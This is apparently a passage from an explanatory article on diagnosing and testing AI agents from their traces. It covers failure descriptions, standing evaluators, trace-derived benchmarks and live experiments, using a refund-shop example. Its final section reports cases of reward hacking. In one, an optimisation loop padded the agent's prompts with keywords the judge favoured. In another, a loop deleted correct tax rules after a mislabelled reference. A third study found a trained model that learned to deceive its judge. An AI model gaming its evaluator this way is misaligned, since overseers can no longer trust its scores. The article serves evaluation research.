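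When agents answered expert-level academic questions, 94 of the 112 wrong answers that used Python (84%) involved code that ran without an error but implemented the wrong mathematical model. Agents cross-checked the result in 19 traces and never caught the mistake. This finding has a frequency and traces to inspect, but the 84% describes only wrong answers and has no comparison group. Zero out of 19 is also consistent with a true catch rate of up to about 18%.

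Investigators test each hypothesis on the whole collection, including the scouts' sample. This hardly matters if the sample is small, but the shop could easily leave those traces out if it copied the design. The frequencies also depend on the extracting model's accuracy, so they may need the same correction as a judge's flag rate.

Testing hypotheses this way can be inexpensive. At Jev's price, asking one yes/no question about each of the 20,000 refund traces would cost about $3.40, and asking 40 questions would cost about $134.

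### How the reports compare

Manglik and colleagues gave the same traces and question to several other systems. The closest rival was Claude Code, a coding agent, with subagents that also split into scouts and investigators but lacked the shared data layer. A judge, Claude Opus 4.6, compared whole reports in pairs and also scored their quality from 0 to 3:

| System | Win rate, spreadsheets and exam questions | Win rate, long professional tasks | Quality |
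|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator | 76.0% | 88.9% | 1.41 |
| Claude Code with subagents | 60.7% | 77.8% | 1.14 |
| Parallel analysts whose lessons are merged | 51.3% | 61.1% | 1.10 |
| Recursive language model | 10.7% | 22.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Code alone | 14.6% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Statistics with a model's write-up | 0% | 10.0% | 0.60 |
| *Insights Generator with one general type of subagent* | 65.6% | 72.2% | 1.21 |
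| *Insights Generator without subagents* | 29.9% | 38.9% | 0.82 |

The rows in italics are ablations, versions with a component removed. Most of the gain in win rate came from having subagents, and a smaller share came from separating scouts from investigators.

The weakness of this comparison is that the judge was a model, the same one that ran all the systems in the main comparison. The researchers repeated the judging with GPT-5.4 as a control. The two judges' rankings correlated at 0.99 and 0.95 on the first two benchmarks and at 0.77 on the professional tasks. A preference peculiar to Claude is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, but both judges might still be biased toward the same kind of report.

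Another result gives some reason for that suspicion. When Insights Generator used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash instead of Opus, its reports beat the Opus reports in every round of judging. But when a coding agent used the reports to improve an agent on the professional tasks, the improved agent solved 34 of 144 tasks with the GLM reports and 42 with the Opus reports. Each figure comes from a single trial, so the gap may be noise, but the reports the judge clearly preferred did not lead to better repairs.

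### Engineers with a report in hand

In the most direct test of whether the reports were useful, twelve professional engineers each had 90 minutes to improve a spreadsheet agent's scaffold (the prompts, tools and code around its model). Half received a report from Insights Generator and half received one from Claude Code with subagents, without knowing which. On 100 new tasks, the average pass rate rose from 27.0% to 57.4% with the Insights Generator reports and to 43.2% with the Claude Code reports (p = 0.016 for the difference in gains).

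All six engineers in a group had the same report, so the study is more a comparison of two reports than of two systems. No group worked without a report, so the study doesn't show how much ordinary debugging would have achieved in the same time. On the professional tasks, with eight engineers per group, the groups' scores were 20.5% and 18.4% (p = 0.053 for the difference), compared with 19.4% for the unmodified scaffold.

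Twelve experts rated individual findings without knowing which system had produced them. The two systems' average ratings were nearly equal, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, and the raters agreed little with one another. Manglik and colleagues therefore treat the agent's improvement as the better measure of a report's quality.

Most of the improvement in the spreadsheet scaffold needed no diagnosis. A coding agent that repaired the scaffold with neither traces nor a report raised the pass rate from 41–44% to 78%. With reports from Insights Generator, it averaged 84% over two trials, one that tied the run without reports and one that beat it.

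The reports mattered more on the professional tasks, where the unmodified scaffold solved about 31 of 144. The coding agent reached 42 with reports from Insights Generator, 35 with no reports, and 32 with reports from Claude Code with subagents. But these figures come from each method's best round, chosen by test score, so luck inflates them.

The gain on those tasks also appeared only without a spending limit, when each round of analysis cost about $174. With limits of $10 to $50 a round, the score stayed at 33 or 34, and below $50 the orchestrator sent out no investigators. In an ablation at the $50 limit, removing the model that extracts features from each trace lowered the score to 19. Removing any other part made no difference distinguishable from noise.

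### Descriptions that exclude their neighbours

A finding also needs a description that applies to the right traces. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, accept a description only if it covers every failure in its group and excludes the most similar failures outside it. In symbols, let *R* be the group and *B* the 15 nearest failures that belong to other groups. A description *c* must satisfy

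*c*(*r*) = 1 for every *r* in *R*, and *c*(*r*) = 0 for every *r* in *B*

A model decides whether the description fits each failure. Suppose the shop's group contains a kettle refund and a jacket refund, both without an eligibility check, and the nearest outsider is the run in which the agent called the check and misread "W2":

| Description | Kettle | Jacket | Misread "W2" | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
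| Breaks the refund procedure | Fits | Fits | Fits | No, too broad |
| Refunds a kettle without calling the eligibility check | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | No, too narrow |
| Issues a refund without calling the eligibility check | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit | Yes |

ProbeAgent also tests whether an error is general to the agent or specific to one task. It builds sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger and change the rest, such as the subject, data or output format. For the shop, a sibling might be a two-item order of garden tools from a customer who writes in a different tone. With at least three siblings, ProbeAgent classifies the error as agent behaviour if it recurs in two thirds of them and as task-specific if it recurs in none.

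Huang and colleagues ran this on 22 combinations of model and scaffold and collected 1,244 failures, which yielded 536 accepted descriptions. They tested 119 explanations on siblings, 94 of them on at least three. Of those 94, 48 recurred in no sibling, 26 in some but fewer than two thirds, and 20 in two thirds or more. An explanation that fits one trace perfectly may therefore be of little use for predicting the next.

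Three siblings is a small sample, though. An error that recurs in 30% of siblings has a 34% chance of appearing in none of the three, so some of the 48 may be real but occasional.

Two annotators agreed fairly well with the descriptions. They judged 30 failures, each paired once with its own description and once with a similar one from another group. They accepted 90.0% of the right descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the wrong ones.

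Generated tests need checking too. An automatic check first confirmed that the reference solution passed each candidate test and that doing nothing failed it. A reviewing model then rejected 638 of the tests that had passed this check, most often because they rewarded a shortcut that avoided the intended work.

### Repairing the place where the error starts

An accepted description still doesn't identify which component to change. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the module where an error appears from the one where it starts. Its system, STRACE, first picks representative failures, then traces each one back through the data and decisions that each step depended on, dropping unrelated steps. It adds new guidance only to the prompt of the module at fault. At the shop, a wrong refund amount appears in the payment call, but the error may start in the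 step that picked the order.

On a benchmark of formal software verification, STRACE raised the success rate of an expert-designed agent from 42.5% to 58.5%, while the best alternative reached 47.2%. STRACE differs from the alternatives both in how it selects traces and in which module it repairs, so this comparison doesn't show how much the choice of module contributed.

### A check that must first catch known failures

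Once the shop has confirmed and repaired the skipped check, it needs to know if the fault returns. In Dar's Taxi, a team writes a standing evaluator for this purpose as a short document. One for the shop could look like this, with invented names for the tools and runs:

```yaml
name: refund-needs-eligibility-check
project: support-agent
description: >
  Any run that calls the refund tool must also call the eligibility check.
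failure_examples:
  - kettle-refund-unchecked
  - jacket-refund-unchecked
filter_sql: |
  SELECT trajectory_id AS id FROM project_steps
  WHERE tool_calls::text ~* 'issue_refund'
success_sql: |
  SELECT trajectory_id AS id FROM project_steps
  WHERE tool_calls::text ~* 'check_eligibility'
```

The filter selects runs that call the refund tool, and the success rule tests whether each of those runs includes the eligibility check. Before Taxi reports on live traffic, it applies the evaluator to the runs listed under `failure_examples`. Each must exist, match the filter and fail the success rule. If one of them passes, Taxi reports an error even if all the live traffic passes too.

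This catches a common mistake. If someone shortens the success pattern to `eligib` and the refund tool has an argument called `eligibility_note`, every refund would pass, including those without a check. The kettle run would pass too, and Taxi would report the evaluator as broken.

| Outcome | Meaning for this evaluator |
|---|---|
| Success | Every refund run called the check |
| Fail | At least one refund run did not |
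| Skip | No run matched the filter, so nothing was tested |
| Error | The definition is broken, for example because a known bad run passed |

Testing the rule on known bad runs doesn't catch every fault. If the shop renames its refund tool, the old examples still match the old name while the filter misses all new refunds, and only the "skip" outcome reveals the problem. An evaluator that marks every run as failed would also pass this test. Taxi's format has no field for known good runs, so the shop should try the rule on some of those separately. This version of the rule also accepts a check that ran after the refund or returned "W2". A stricter rule would compare the order and results of the calls.

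Taxi can also ask a decision model a yes/no question instead of running a query. This works badly when one bad run is enough for the evaluator to fail. Even with a specificity of 99%, the model would wrongly flag about 200 of the shop's 20,000 refunds, and the evaluator would fail every day.

### Tests cut from deployment traces

Evaluating live traffic reveals a fault only after it has affected a customer. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns recorded failures into tests that a team can run before release. A user describes an unwanted behaviour in plain words. Code then scans all the traces for signs of it, such as a certain order of tool calls, and a small model checks the candidates. TraceDance cuts each confirmed trace just before the bad decision. The model under test receives everything up to the cut and writes the next turn, which a panel of three judges grades with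 a rubric written for that behaviour.

For the kettle refund, the cut would come after the policy lookup. A good next turn calls the eligibility check, and a bad one calls the refund tool. The test doesn't execute the call, so it needs no payment system or copy of the order database.

Min and colleagues built 107 benchmarks, containing 4,125 test cases, from 252,557 sessions with two deployed agent systems, one for coding and one for general tool use. Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 cases, and both confirmed that the original trace showed the requested behaviour in 84 of them. On those 84, the panel agreed with the human pass/fail verdicts 81.0% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, but it tended to score more generously.

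Nine leading models passed only 26.7% of the cases on average. They passed 67.9% of the cases that required a well-formed next tool call, but only 8.1% of those that required a check before proceeding. Failing to perform such a check is also the fault in the shop example.

These figures come from cases where a deployed agent had already gone wrong, which are much harder than ordinary traffic. Only 38.1% of failed responses, or roughly 28% of all responses, repeated the bad behaviour. Most of the other failures avoided it but didn't handle the situation well enough. The method works only for behaviours that code can detect. It also grades a single turn, so the rubric needs to allow for a model that would sensibly ask the customer a question first.

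### Live experiments between versions

Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that customers are better off. In a live experiment, or A/B test, the shop assigns customers at random to the old or the new agent and compares the results over the same period. It should randomize by customer rather than by trace, so that nobody meets both versions in one conversation. Monitoring products have begun to support live experiments. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports a feature that compares agent versions on production traffic.

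The sample size needed depends on the outcome being measured. To have an 80% chance of detecting that skipped checks have halved from 0.5% of refunds to 0.25%, the shop needs about 9,400 refunds per version, or one day's traffic. To detect a fall from 10% to 9.5% in the share of customers who write again within a week, it needs about 55,000 customers per version.

Published experiments show that such loops can help, though often by small amounts:

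- *Support at Airbnb.* Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, had support staff mark which suggested replies they preferred and which knowledge was relevant or missing, then used these labels to update the models. A production pilot reported 8.4% more helpful replies and a 4.5% rise in the rate at which staff adopted suggestions. Neither figure measures whether customers' problems were solved.
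- *Support at Nubank.* *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* reports higher customer satisfaction in five deployments and a strong correlation between scores in offline simulations and results with real customers.
- *Explanations for recommended titles.* The team behind *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* tested explanations that met its judge's standard on tens of millions of members for five weeks. Sessions in which members found something to play rose by 0.3%. The other group had no explanations at all, so the test shows that the feature helps, not that a higher judge score helps more.

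The team behind the last of these considers good judge scores necessary for users to benefit, but not sufficient.

Experiments can also produce findings that are due to chance. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compared 24 candidate versions with the one in production and reported 12 measures for each experiment. If no candidate had any effect, those 288 comparisons would yield about 14 "significant" results at the 5% level. In one experiment, fewer dismissed suggestions (p = 0.045) and more recurring use (p = 0.022) looked like improvements, but neither passed the corrected threshold of 0.05/12 = 0.0042, while reductions in the time to produce and display a suggestion did.

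*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) explains why a judge can be highly accurate at predicting the winner of an experiment and still be useless as a replacement for it. In published collections of web page tests, the new design usually wins, so a judge that always picks the changed page is right about 75% to 85% of the time without adding any information. Most of the paper's own attempts at prediction gave negative results, although its researchers had fixed their hypotheses in advance.

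### When the system learns to please the judge

The danger grows when a program automatically optimises the agent for the judge's score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of running such optimisation loops in production, mostly for contract review. One loop rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with keywords the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not improve.

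Errors in the reference labels had similar effects. A software bug had marked a contract without required tax clauses as acceptable. The agent correctly objected, the judge counted this as a mistake, and the loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In a one-off evaluation, the wrong score would have misled readers without changing the agent.

Tuning the judge carries the same risk. One judge's scores exactly matched the reference labels on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. That implies an exact match on about 41% of the other 39. A model supplied the reference labels for those 39, which may explain part of the gap.

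Wahi's main remedy is to let fixed rules overrule the judge. Code rejects any change that breaks the output format or adds too many examples, even if the judge approves it. Some test cases also stay hidden from the models that propose and review changes. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this good evidence of a general improvement, but on 19 cases, 10.5 points is only two cases. Hidden cases also detect only overfitting to the visible cases. If the same judge grades them, an agent that has learned which keywords the judge rewards will do well on them too.

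*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger pressure, with models trained on judges' scores. Ordinary judges' scores kept rising during training, while a stronger reference judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the reference judge's scores rose too, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that at least one trained model had learned to deceive it. That model's outputs also scored well on a public benchmark that used a different judge. A second judge is therefore a useful check, but its high scores don't guarantee that the outputs are good.

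The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) uses live traces to fill review queues and build sets of cases to replay. The traces never change prompts or rules directly, so the team can inspect and reverse changes.

The shop should also keep some measures out of the optimising program's reach. The Copilot team used a judge in training, but its live experiments measured what developers did with the suggestions. Suppose the shop's program has worked for a month to reduce flags for unsupported promises, and the agent now adds "in line with our refund policy" to most replies:

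| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traces that the judge flags | 13% | 8% |
| Planted promises that the judge catches, in each version's style | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Customers who write again within a week | 10% | 10% |

The second row shows that the judge has become easier to fool, and the third gives no sign that customers are better off. The shop should therefore reject the new prompt, even though the first row alone looks like a success, and add replies with the stock phrase to the judge's calibration set.
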